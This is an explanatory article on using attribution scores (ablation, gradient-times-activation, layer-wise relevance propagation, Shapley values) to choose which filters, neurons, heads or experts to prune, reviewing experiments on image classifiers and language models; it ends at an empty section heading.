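# Using attribution scores to decide what to prune from neural networks and mixture-of-experts models

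## What attribution scores measure and how they guide pruning

Pruning permanently deletes parts of a trained neural network to make it smaller or faster. The network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. A component is any part that can be removed: a weight, a neuron (one unit with its single output), a filter (the image-processing counterpart of a neuron), an attention head (a part of a language model that carries information from one word to another) or a whole layer. Engineers need a way to choose which components to delete.

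Researchers developed attribution methods to explain single decisions, for example by showing which pixels of a photograph led a classifier to answer "cat". The arithmetic that splits credit for an answer among pixels can also split it among a network's internal components. Each component then has an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the network's output, or to its loss (the measure of error that training reduces), on given inputs. The set of scores for one network is its attribution map. Whether it is sound to prune a component because its score is low depends on what the score measures, and the methods in common use measure different things.

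### Why and how engineers prune

Trained networks are usually larger than their tasks require. VGG-16, an image classifier often used as a test case, has about 138 million weights, takes up more than 500 megabytes and needs 15.5 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture, according to *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019). Yeom and colleagues note that the extra size helps during training but is a burden afterwards. Some parts become inactive during training and stay inactive, and a user may want only two of a network's ten output categories. The burden is greater with large language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their weights alone can take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025).

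Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons. Removing a neuron also removes its incoming and outgoing weights, so the weight matrices shrink and ordinary hardware runs them faster. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, which leaves matrices of the original size with zeros scattered through them. This allows much more freedom in choosing what to remove, and Hatefi and colleagues observe that it typically reaches higher levels of sparsity. However, *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) and *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) both stress that standard chips gain little speed from scattered zeros.

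Pruning with attribution scores is usually done in a loop. The engineer runs the network on a calibration set, a collection of sample inputs (sometimes called reference samples), and averages each component's score over the samples. The engineer then ranks the components by average score and removes the lowest-ranked ones. Fine-tuning, which means training the network further, can then repair some of the damage. The loop repeats until the network reaches the target size or its performance falls too far. For an image classifier, performance usually means accuracy. For a language model, it is often perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

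The calibration set matters as much as the formula. Hatefi and colleagues use general text to compress a model for general use, examples of one task to isolate the components behind that task, and toxic outputs to find components to remove. A component that works only on French text will score near zero on an English calibration set, whatever the method.

Pruning methods differ in how often they repeat the cycle of scoring, deleting and retraining. Molchanov and colleagues deleted one feature map (the output of one filter) at a time, fine-tuning the network and recomputing the scores between deletions. One-shot pruning scores the network once, deletes everything below a threshold, and does no retraining. Retraining can hide a bad score. Ancona and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which random deletion did about as well as any criterion once the network had enough fine-tuning. They argue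 that the choice of score matters when retraining is impossible or ineffective, for instance because the original data are not public.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary language model every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer, a large block of weights that transforms each token on its own. A layer of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model holds many alternative blocks, the experts. A small router scores them for each token and picks the top few. If $S(x)$ is the set of experts chosen for a token whose numerical representation is $x$, the layer's output is

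$$y(x) = \sum_{e \in S(x)} g_e(x)\, E_e(x),$$

where $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $g_e(x)$ is its gate weight, the factor the router assigns to it. The other experts do no computation for that token.

*From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) reports how many weights two mixture-of-experts models use per token. Mixtral, an early open-weight example, picks two of eight experts in each layer and uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. In almost every layer, its router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two shared experts process every token.

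A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts for each token, but the next token may need any of the others, so all of them have to stay in memory. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) calls this the "memory wall" and gives the example of a 671-billion-weight model that needs a cluster of machines with terabytes of graphics memory, no matter how few experts are active at a time. Deleting an expert frees its memory but saves almost no computation, because the router still picks the same number of experts for each token. Some pruning criteria apply only to experts, such as how often the router picks each one, while four more general scores apply to any component.

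### Ablation and its first-order estimate

Ablation is the direct test: switch a component off and measure the change. If $L$ is the loss on the calibration set, the ablation score of component $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = L(\text{without } i) - L(\text{with } i).$$

The idea dates to the late 1980s, when *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky) defined a unit's relevance as this difference and removed the least relevant units one by one. Soon afterwards, *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) ranked individual weights by an estimate based on the curvature of the error. In the early 1990s, *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork) refined that estimate in a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon.

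Ablation takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own run over the whole calibration set. Ranking the feature maps in VGG-16, for example, takes 4,224 runs, one for each map. Molchanov and colleagues treat the ablation ranking as an "oracle", an ideal against which to judge scores that need less compute. They distinguish the signed change in loss, which favours deletions that lower the loss, from its absolute size, which penalises any change.

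The most common cheap substitute is the gradient-times-activation score, which Molchanov and colleagues derive as follows. Let $h$ be the component's output and treat the loss as a function of $h$ while everything else in the network stays fixed. A Taylor expansion around the current value gives the loss at $h = 0$:

$$L(0) = L(h) - h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} + \frac{h^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h^2}\Big|_{\xi},$$

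where $\xi$ lies somewhere between 0 and $h$. Dropping the last term leaves

$$|L(0) - L(h)| \approx \left| h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \right|.$$

One forward pass gives $h$ for every component, and one backward pass, as in training, gives every gradient $\partial L/\partial h$, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of components. Mozer and Smolensky had derived the same quantity in a different way. They multiplied each unit's output by an imaginary switch set to 1 and took the negative of the error's derivative with respect to the switch, which equals $-h\,\partial L/\partial h$.

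Nearly four decades later, *DADP* (2026) still uses the formula, applying it to single weights. For a weight $w$ that carries activation $a$ into a unit with summed input $y$, the first-order loss change is $|w\,a\,\partial L/\partial y|$. *DADP* divides this by $|w|$ to get $|a\,\partial L/\partial y|$, the sensitivity per unit of weight. A large weight and a tiny one can therefore get the same score even though deleting the large one would do far more damage. Other scores for single weights, such as Wanda, don't use gradients.

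The estimate extends a tangent line from $h$ to zero. This is accurate if the loss is close to a straight line over that distance, but badly wrong if the current point happens to lie on a flat stretch. A fully trained network is at such a point almost by definition, because training stops when the gradient is near zero. Le Cun and colleagues concluded that the first-order term was useless and kept the second-order one, which gives a weight $u_k$ the score $\tfrac{1}{2} h_{kk} u_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to $u_k$. Molchanov and colleagues responded that the product $h\,\partial L/\partial h$ averages out to zero over many examples but its absolute value does not. They therefore take the absolute value for each example before averaging, and report better accuracy that way.

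Gradient-times-activation scores do not help when the loss is zero on every example. Ancona and colleagues built a network of four hidden units that computes the larger of two numbers without error. Its units are ReLUs, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. Three of them are necessary and the fourth has no influence on the output, but every gradient of the squared error is zero, so all four units get a score of zero. Mozer and Smolensky had run into a milder form of this problem, and used absolute error for scoring while still training with squared error.

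### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) normally starts from the network's output instead of its loss. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it to mark the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. After an ordinary forward pass, a backward pass takes the output $f(x)$ as the total relevance, divides it among the units one layer down, divides each of those shares among the units below, and so on to the input. Under the conservation rule the shares in every layer add up to the same total:

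$$f(x) = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)}.$$

Conservation does not by itself settle who gets what. Bach and colleagues construct a division that obeys the rule and yet gives every input the same sign as the output, as if no pixel could ever count against the classifier's answer. So LRP needs a further rule for each step. The basic rule divides in proportion to contribution. If unit $i$ has output $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and

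$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i} z_{ij} + b_j.$$

Here $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$, a constant that it adds to its inputs. The bias also absorbs some relevance, so the units' shares can sum to more or less than the total. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares become very large. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs a little more relevance. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) reports that, without this constant, the basic rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, up to a scaling factor. The rule therefore has the same weakness where the function is flat.

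Another rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves the positive ones only:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\, R_j,$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Bach and colleagues require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, whereas *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts a minus sign before $\beta$ and requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The two conventions coincide in this case.

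Yeom and colleagues chose the positive-only rule for pruning. They argue that its scores shift less abruptly than gradient scores when the calibration samples change slightly, and that conservation makes scores from different layers comparable. Gradient scores need to be rescaled layer by layer, as Molchanov and colleagues do. These properties are useful, but a relevance score only measures a component's share of credit. The conservation rule doesn't take into account what the network would output without the component, so only experiments can show whether a component with a small share is safe to delete.

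### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For pruning, the players are the components of a layer, and $v(S)$ is the output or performance of the network when only the components in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ components in the full set $N$, component $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

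Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, interpret the weights in terms of the order in which components are switched on. The Shapley value of component $i$ is the average increase in $v$ when $i$ is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching on the components one at a time. Ordinary ablation measures this increase only when $i$ is switched on last.

The Shapley value is the only formula with the following four properties. The scores add up to the difference between the full network and the empty one. Interchangeable components get equal scores. A component that never changes anything gets zero. If a game is a weighted combination of two others, its scores are the same weighted combination of theirs. Ancona and colleagues compared five criteria on a four-unit network, and only the Shapley value scored the units correctly. It gave zero to the unit without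 influence, equal scores to the two symmetric units that are each active half the time, and a higher score to the unit that is always active. Shapley values can also be negative, so they can identify units that harm performance.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a run for every subset of units, which Ancona and colleagues consider infeasible beyond 15 to 20 units. They instead estimate the values by sampling random orders of the units. With five samples per unit and 100 images, this took between 4 and 22 seconds for one layer of a VGG-16 on a single graphics card. For the layers of a language model, even sampling takes a lot of computation, so *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) trains a small surrogate network to predict the performance of any pruned version and estimates the Shapley values from its predictions.

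Every attribution score depends on what counts as a component being absent. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Against a reference of (0, 0), each factor gets half the credit. Against (1, 0), the second factor gets all of it. Pruning doesn't have to use zero as the reference, even though deletion replaces an output with zero and gradient-times-activation implicitly uses zero too. Mozer and Smolensky pointed out that a unit whose activity hardly varies could be replaced by a constant in the next layer's biases. Such a unit may look vital when compared with zero, but removing it may have almost no effect if its average contribution is first added to those biases.

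### Low-impact, redundant and underused components

A low score can have several causes. The pruner wants to find low-impact components, which are those whose removal changes little. A component may have low impact because it is redundant, meaning that another component does the same thing, or because it is underused, meaning that it is rarely active, but neither property guarantees low impact.

Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network with two hidden units on a task of sixteen cases. One unit learned a general rule that covers fifteen of them, and the other learned the single exception. The exception unit's relevance was 0.17, compared with 1.49 for the rule unit. Removing the exception unit is reasonable if one mistake in sixteen is acceptable. But no other unit handles that case, and a calibration set that lacks it would not reveal the error. When they scored the same network with squared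 error, the order reversed (0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit), because the exception is the last case the network learns and accounts for most of the remaining error.

A frequently used expert is not necessarily important. Zhang notes that the router may often pick an expert even though the other experts picked at the same time already supply what that expert adds. A score for one component at a time cannot capture this redundancy, because it is a relation between components.

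### Two units, either of which can go

The smallest example needs only two units, with outputs $a$ and $b$. Shrikumar and colleagues use it to show that both ablation and gradients mishandle saturation, the point at which more input no longer changes the output. Let the network compute $y = \min(1, a+b)$, and let $a = b = 1$. Two ReLUs in the next layer can do this:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1) = 2 - 1 = 1.$$

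Ablating $a$ or $b$ alone leaves $\min(1, 1) = 1$, so the output does not change and both units have an ablation score of 0. The gradient of $y$ with respect to either unit is $1 - 1 = 0$, because a small change in the unit moves both ReLUs equally, so gradient-times-activation is also 0.

The basic LRP rule starts with a relevance of 1 at the output. The two ReLUs contribute 2 and −1 to the output, so they receive relevances of 2 and −1. The first ReLU passes 1 to each of $a$ and $b$. The second has contributions of 1 from $a$, 1 from $b$ and −1 from its bias, which sum to 1, so it passes −1 to each of $a$ and $b$ and +1 to the bias. In total, $a$ and $b$ each receive 0, and the bias receives all the relevance.

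The positive-only rule ignores the second ReLU because its contribution is negative. The first ReLU receives all the relevance, which is 1, and splits it evenly between $a$ and $b$, so each scores ½. Their Shapley values are also ½, because whichever unit is switched on first raises $y$ from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, and each unit comes first in one of the two orders.

Those two scores agree partly by luck. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ equals the original for all nonnegative $a$ and $b$, but in this form the positive-only rule gives all the credit to the constant 1 and none to the units. The Shapley value stays at ½ because it depends only on the outputs with units on or off. In the original form, the positive-only rule also gives the second ReLU a score of 0, even though deleting that ReLU would double the output from 1 to 2.

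Pruning both units reduces $y$ to 0, so we can prune either one but not both. You can't tell this from any of the scores. Comparing two other functions of the same units shows that reading the scores more carefully would not help.

| Function, at $a = b = 1$ | Fall in $y$ without $a$ | Fall in $y$ without $b$ | Fall in $y$ without both | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
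| $1$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |

The ablation scores for $\min(1, a+b)$ match those of a network in which both units contribute nothing, while its Shapley values match those of a network in which both units are needed. Neither column alone distinguishes all three rows, but the two together do. An ablation score of zero with a positive Shapley value is a reasonable sign of redundancy.

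With more units, even ablation scores and Shapley values together may not determine which units can be deleted together. Suppose four units all have output 1, and $a$ backs up $b$ while $c$ backs up $d$, so that $y = \tfrac12\min(1, a+b) + \tfrac12\min(1, c+d)$. Every unit has an ablation score of 0 and a Shapley value of ¼. Deleting $a$ and $c$ leaves the output unchanged, but deleting $a$ and $b$ halves it. If $a$ instead backs up $c$ and $b$ backs up $d$, all the scores stay the same, but now deleting $a$ and $c$ halves the output and deleting $a$ and $b$ leaves it unchanged.

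Early pruning papers found that interactions between weights also matter in trained networks. Le Cun and colleagues' method, Optimal Brain Damage, predicts the damage from a set of deletions by adding up the scores of the individual weights, which ignores interactions. For a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the prediction held until about 800 of them (roughly 30%) had been deleted. The actual error then diverged from the prediction, which they attributed partly to the missing interaction terms. Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions in every problem they examined. In a nine-weight network that computes XOR, Optimal Brain Damage deleted the wrong weight, and retraining could not repair the damage. Their own method uses all pairwise second derivatives and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion, and it chose correctly every time. However, it requires a matrix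 with one row and one column for every weight, which is impractical for a network with billions of weights.

A defence that needs less computation is to score again after each deletion. Once $a$ is deleted, the ablation score of $b$ rises from 0 to 1, so a second round would keep $b$. One-shot pruning lacks this protection. Repeated scoring can still miss the best set. In $y = \min(1, a + \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 c)$, again with every output at 1, all three ablation scores are 0. If $a$ is deleted first, both $b$ and $c$ must be kept, whereas deleting $b$ and $c$ leaves only $a$ to keep. Guaranteeing the best set would require trying every subset, which Molchanov and colleagues put at $2^{4224}$ trials for the feature maps of VGG-16.

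## Filters in image classifiers

Researchers first used relevance scores as a pruning criterion on image classifiers. A filter slides over the image, or over the output of the layer below, and produces a feature map with one value for each position. To score each filter, Yeom and colleagues ran LRP on sample images, added up the relevance at all positions of the filter's feature map and averaged the sums over the images. They then repeatedly deleted the lowest-scoring filters and their connections, removing 5% of the original number of filters each time, and recomputed the scores on the smaller network.

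They changed LRP to start the backward pass from 1 for the correct class of every image, instead of from the network's output, so that images the network was sure about did not count more than the others.

They compared LRP with the size of a filter's weights (which needs no sample images), the size of the gradient, and gradient times activation. Unlike LRP, these three scores need to be rescaled layer by layer. Without rescaling, pruning with them sometimes cut every path from the input to the output.

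### Three thousand neurons and very little overlap

Yeom and colleagues first tested small networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, which sorted points in a plane into two or four classes. They scored the neurons on between 1 and 200 fresh points per class, deleted the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons at once without retraining, and repeated every setting 50 times with new random draws.

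The table gives the percentage of training points that the networks classified correctly when the scores came from five points per class.

| Dataset | Before pruning | LRP | Weight size | Gradient-times-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (two classes) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 84.7 |
| Circle (two classes) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 87.2 |
| Multi (four classes) | 95.0 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 77.3 |

Gradient-times-activation improved with more samples, but with 100 per class it still did worse than LRP with five. With only one sample per class, LRP also did badly, reaching only 63% on the four-class problem, and weight size was the best of the four methods.

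One problem with gradient-times-activation was its unstable ranking of the most important neurons. When Yeom and colleagues drew ten new points per class, most of the 250 lowest-ranked neurons, which would be pruned first, stayed the same (83% to 92%, depending on the dataset), but only 46% to 51% of the 250 highest-ranked did. For LRP, the overlap among the highest-ranked neurons was 93% to 94%.

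Pruning by LRP and by weight size preserved the networks about equally well, but the two criteria ranked mostly different neurons lowest. Depending on the dataset, between 0.2% and 9.8% of the 250 neurons with the lowest LRP scores were also among the 250 with the smallest weights. Two sets of 250 drawn at random from 3,000 would share 8.3% on average. On two of the three datasets, the overlap was below that chance level, and the overlap between the 250 neurons that each criterion ranked highest was close to it. Yeom and colleagues concluded that the two scores lead to "valid, yet completely different pruning solutions".

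### Large classifiers, with and without retraining

The main experiments started with networks trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Yeom and colleagues adapted these networks to smaller datasets and then pruned them, fine-tuning after every step. The networks included VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper classifier with shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output.

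On Scene 15, a set of about 4,500 pictures of 15 kinds of scene, deleting 55% of the filters lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 88.28% to 85.38% with LRP, 80.26% with gradient-times-activation and 80.17% with weight size. The choice of score mattered less on VGG-16, where accuracy fell from 88.59% to 83.99% with LRP and to between 82% and 83% with the other three scores.

Deleting the same number of filters can leave networks that differ in size and computation. The VGG-16 pruned by LRP kept about 50 million weights and needed 6.9 billion multiplications per image, while the one pruned by gradient-times-activation kept 53 million weights and needed 4.7 billion multiplications. They differ because LRP and weight size mostly removed filters in the later layers, while the two gradient-based scores removed more from the earlier ones. Early filters hold few weights but slide over large feature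 maps, so deleting them saves computation. The last filters of VGG-16 feed into its very large fully connected layers, so deleting those saves memory.

On ResNet-50, pruning with LRP left a larger network than pruning with gradient-times-activation, with 13.7 million weights against 12.1 million and 3.0 billion multiplications against 2.5 billion. Some of LRP's five-point lead over gradient-times-activation may therefore come from the larger network. Network size can't explain LRP's lead over pruning by weight size, which left an even larger network.

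The gaps between scores were wider without fine-tuning. In each of 20 runs, Yeom and colleagues picked three ImageNet classes at random, removed the outputs for the other 997, scored the filters on ten images per class and pruned without any retraining. LRP's largest lead over gradient-times-activation at any pruning rate was 9.6 percentage points on VGG-16, 61.8 on ResNet-18 and 51.8 on ResNet-50. Its largest leads over weight size were 27.1, 48.3 and 30.2 points on the same three networks.

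In a similar test on telling cats from dogs, accuracy stayed close to 100% as they pruned by LRP, and they report deleting more than 99% of the filters. This is partly because the task is easy. When they built harder two-way problems from pictures of aircraft, birds and cars, they could remove fewer filters before accuracy fell, although LRP still allowed the most pruning. In 2 of the 20 cats-and-dogs runs on VGG-16, accuracy dropped sharply when about half the filters were gone and then recovered as pruning went on, which remains unexplained.

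### Rules that make good heatmaps and rules that prune well

Yeom and colleagues used the positive-only rule in every layer and left open whether other LRP rules would prune better. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) searched for the best combination of rules. They divided each network into four stretches, from the first quarter of the hidden layers to the final classification layers, and allowed a different rule in each. The search also covered whether to rank components by relevance or by its absolute value. They tested each combination by pruning the network at 20 rates from 0% to 95%, without retraining, and chose the one with the highest average accuracy across those rates.

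The networks included the vision transformer ViT-B-16, an image classifier with attention heads like those of a language model. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 20 pruning rates when the networks had only three ImageNet classes to distinguish. The heatmap column uses LRP rules that earlier work recommended for marking the important pixels of an image. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

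| Components | LRP tuned for pruning | LRP rules for heatmaps | Positive-only LRP | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18 filters | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 filters | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B-16 neurons | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ViT-B-16 attention heads | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

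The best settings for filters were to use the basic LRP rule, with its small constant in the denominator, in nearly every layer and to remove the filters with relevance closest to zero first. The basic rule did equally well on attention heads, with a score of 0.85, so most of the gain over the positive-only rule does not require an elaborate search.

The sign of the relevance explains much of the difference. A filter with strongly negative relevance for "corgi" may be one that detects cats, and deleting it changes the network's answers just as deleting a corgi filter does. The positive-only rule cannot capture this effect, just as it did not capture the effect of the second ReLU in the two-unit example.

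In the heatmap column, the rules come within 0.03 of the tuned ones for filters in all three rows, but they fall well behind in the vision transformer, at 0.75 against 0.87 for neurons. This gap is more surprising because people who design LRP rules usually test them by deleting pixels in order of relevance and measuring how fast the network's answer changes, and pruning looks like the same test carried out inside the network.

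Conversely, when Hatefi and colleagues used their best pruning rules for the transformer to draw heatmaps, the maps were noisier than those from the specialised rules and did worse in a pixel-deletion test on about 1,000 images. The researchers suggest that the basic rule's scores are noisy at individual pixels but less so in the middle of the network, and that summing relevance over a whole filter or head averages out much of the remaining noise. A heatmap needs every pixel's score to be right, whereas pruning only needs the total for each component to be right. A convincing heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the same scores can be used to choose components that are safe to remove.

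LRP scores also depend on how a network is written. So before scoring their ResNets, Yeom and colleagues merged each batch-normalisation layer, which rescales a filter's output, into the preceding filter.

All of these figures come from networks given a much simpler task. When ResNet-18 and a version of VGG-16 had to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Hatefi and colleagues could remove only a couple of percent of the weights before accuracy fell. With three classes, they could remove 41% of ResNet-18's filters and keep 95% of the original accuracy. Much of what they pruned was capacity for the other 997 classes. The vision transformer lost no meaningful accuracy on the full task up to a pruning rate of about 20%.

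### Following a filter down to zero

Integrated gradients did poorly in that table, barely above random on VGG-16. In *SInGE*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) built a successful pruning score on the same idea but used a different path. Hatefi and colleagues varied the input image, while SInGE shrinks the weights of the neuron or filter being considered for deletion.

The aim is to avoid the errors that gradient scores make on flat stretches. If $W$ holds a neuron's weights, $F$ is the network and $\mu$ is a number slightly below 1, SInGE computes

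$$C(W) = \sum_{s=0}^{S} \|\mu^s W\| \cdot \|\nabla_{\mu^s W} F\|.$$

At each step, the method multiplies the weights by $\mu$, measures the gradient again, multiplies the size of the gradient by the size of the shrunken weights, and adds the product to the total. A neuron whose gradient starts small gets a low score only if the gradient stays small as the weights shrink toward zero. When Yvinec and colleagues plotted the gradients of individual neurons in a ResNet-56, some rose steeply as the weights shrank, so those neurons would have looked safe to delete if the gradient had been measured only at the start.

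SInGE tested its score on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where the unpruned ResNet-56 reaches 93.46% accuracy. With 85% of the weights removed, accuracy was 19.1% when pruning by weight size, 90.3% by weight size times gradient, and 92.8% by SInGE's score. With 90% removed, accuracy fell to 10% with the first two methods, the same as random guessing, and to 85.4% with SInGE's.

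Yvinec and colleagues describe these as results without fine-tuning. In another comparison, they pruned the same network to the same size, fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps and got 92.59%, which is no better than their result without fine-tuning. Either pruning with this score left almost nothing for fine-tuning to repair, or the two experiments differ in some other way, so the size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain. The ranking of the scores is easier to believe, since it was the same at all three pruning rates they tried.

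The full method also recomputes the scores after every deletion and fine-tunes between deletions.

### Adding weight size to relevance

Since LRP and weight size select such different neurons, combining them might do better than either alone. Chiasserini, Malandrino and colleagues tried this on VGG-16 with ImageNet in *Combining Relevance and Magnitude for Resource-saving DNN Pruning* (2024). They rescaled both quantities to between 0 and 1 and took a weighted sum. After 10 rounds of training, they deleted the filters with the lowest sums and trained the smaller network for another 40 rounds. They wanted to save bandwidth when a phone and a nearby server train a network together.

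Chiasserini and colleagues found that relevance alone gave substantially lower accuracy than weight size alone, and that combining them did best. This need not contradict Yeom and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Ordinary LRP scores depend on the size of the weights. Chiasserini and colleagues instead scored each weight by adding the relevance of the values it connects, so its own size does not enter directly. A weight close to zero gets a high score if it links a relevant input to a relevant output. Including weight size corrects for this, which may be why the combination helped. Their result is therefore only weak evidence about whether weight size would improve an ordinary LRP score.

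### Medical images

In *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to networks that hospitals might want to run on modest hardware. They trained three architectures (VGG19, ResNet50 and a vision transformer) on four medical datasets, including bone X-rays, endoscopy images and fetal ultrasound scans. Using ten training images per class, they scored neurons by LRP, by integrated gradients and by DL-Backtrace, a relevance method from their own company, then set the weights of the lowest-scoring neurons to zero.

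Averaged over all datasets and architectures, pruning by LRP reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points at a pruning rate of 30%, 20 points at 50% and 38 points at 70%. The other two methods lost between 3 and 6 points at 30%, and all three did equally badly at 70%. Results differed widely between architectures. Vision transformers often tolerated pruning rates of 65% to 80%, VGG networks typically lost less than 5 points at 50%, and ResNets tolerated only about 30%. Malik and colleagues' claim that they pruned up to 80–85% with minimal loss applies only to the transformers, and only in some settings.

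They also compared picking the sample images at random, by the network's confidence, and by grouping similar images and sampling from each group. They favour grouping, but with LRP the three options differed by about one percentage point for most pruning rates, while results varied by up to 30 points between datasets and architectures.

The study compares attribution methods only with one another and has no control in which neurons are deleted at random or by weight size. Its results therefore can't rule out that an oversized network might lose any 30% of its neurons harmlessly.

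### Random pruning as a control

Hatefi and colleagues compared attribution-based pruning with random deletion, and for filters the attribution scores did much better. On the three-class task, random deletion could remove only 5% or 6% of the filters before accuracy fell below 95% of its original level, while tuned LRP could remove between 26% and 45%, depending on the network. The scores therefore contain information about which filters the reduced task needs. For attention heads, however, the positive-only rule scored 0.74 and integrated gradients 0.75, both slightly worse than random deletion at 0.76.

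In a tougher test, *C-SWAP* (Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad, 2025) compared many attribution methods with random deletion, without any fine-tuning. It scored each method out of 100, using the area under the curve of accuracy against the percentage of weights removed.

| Criterion | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ten ImageNet classes | Vision transformer, ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
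| Weight size | 26.0 | 24.0 | 40.1 |
| Tuned LRP | 65.6 | 18.2 | 36.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 | 44.0 |
| Ablation, ranked once | 49.5 | 42.3 | 38.5 |
| Ablation, pruning as it goes (C-SWAP) | 72.1 | 80.3 | 68.1 |

Pruning by attribution scores works far better than random deletion on ResNet-18 but worse on ResNet-50, where LRP does worst of all. Hatefi and colleagues, however, found that LRP was clearly the best method on ResNet-50. Bauvin and colleagues think that scores tied to individual classes do not combine into a good measure of a neuron's overall importance in a complex network.

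Another possible reason is that a ResNet's shortcut connections add the outputs of different layers, so those outputs must have the same number of channels. Physically removing one filter then requires removing its counterparts in other layers, even if they scored highly. Bauvin and colleagues argue that earlier LRP pruning, which only masked neurons, did not capture these interactions.

C-SWAP uses ablation. For each neuron, it cuts the outgoing connections and measures how the probability of the correct answer changes on 128 images per class. It then runs a statistical test for each class to check whether the change is more than noise. Working backwards from the output layer, it keeps a neuron that significantly helps at least one class and deletes any other before testing the next. Like rescoring after each deletion, this keeps one of any two neurons that do the same job.

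The last two rows of the table use the same ablation test, but one ranks all the neurons in advance on the intact network, while the other updates the scores as it deletes neurons. On ResNet-50, the first scores 42.3 and the second scores 80.3. Updating the scores made a bigger difference than any change of formula among the other rows, but it is slow, taking about 50 minutes for a layer of 2,048 neurons.

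When retraining follows pruning, the choice of score seems to matter much less. In *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022) randomly chose what share of filters to remove from each layer, then removed the lowest-scoring ones. They drew many configurations, kept the five most accurate after a quick repair, fine-tuned those and trained the best one for longer. This method is less random than deleting arbitrary filters, and it includes a search over configurations.

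The results matched or beat those of many purpose-built pruning algorithms that start from a trained network. Li and colleagues also tried six scores within layers, including a form of ablation and a gradient-based estimate. Under equal conditions, the elaborate scores did about as well as weight size, and no score was clearly best. The length of fine-tuning had a strong effect. They did not test LRP, but its small lead on the fine-tuned VGG-16 is consistent with these findings.

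Li and colleagues explain this by noting that networks with slightly different numbers of filters per layer have similar accuracy, so a random search only has to land somewhere in a region of good solutions. This also helps explain the toy experiment, where pruning by LRP and pruning by weight size first removed almost entirely different sets of neurons, yet both preserved the network, so neither set is uniquely the unimportant part.

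Deleting both sets at once would show whether their neurons contribute nothing or, like the two units in the earlier example, compensate for one another.

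## Attention heads that seem idle until others are removed

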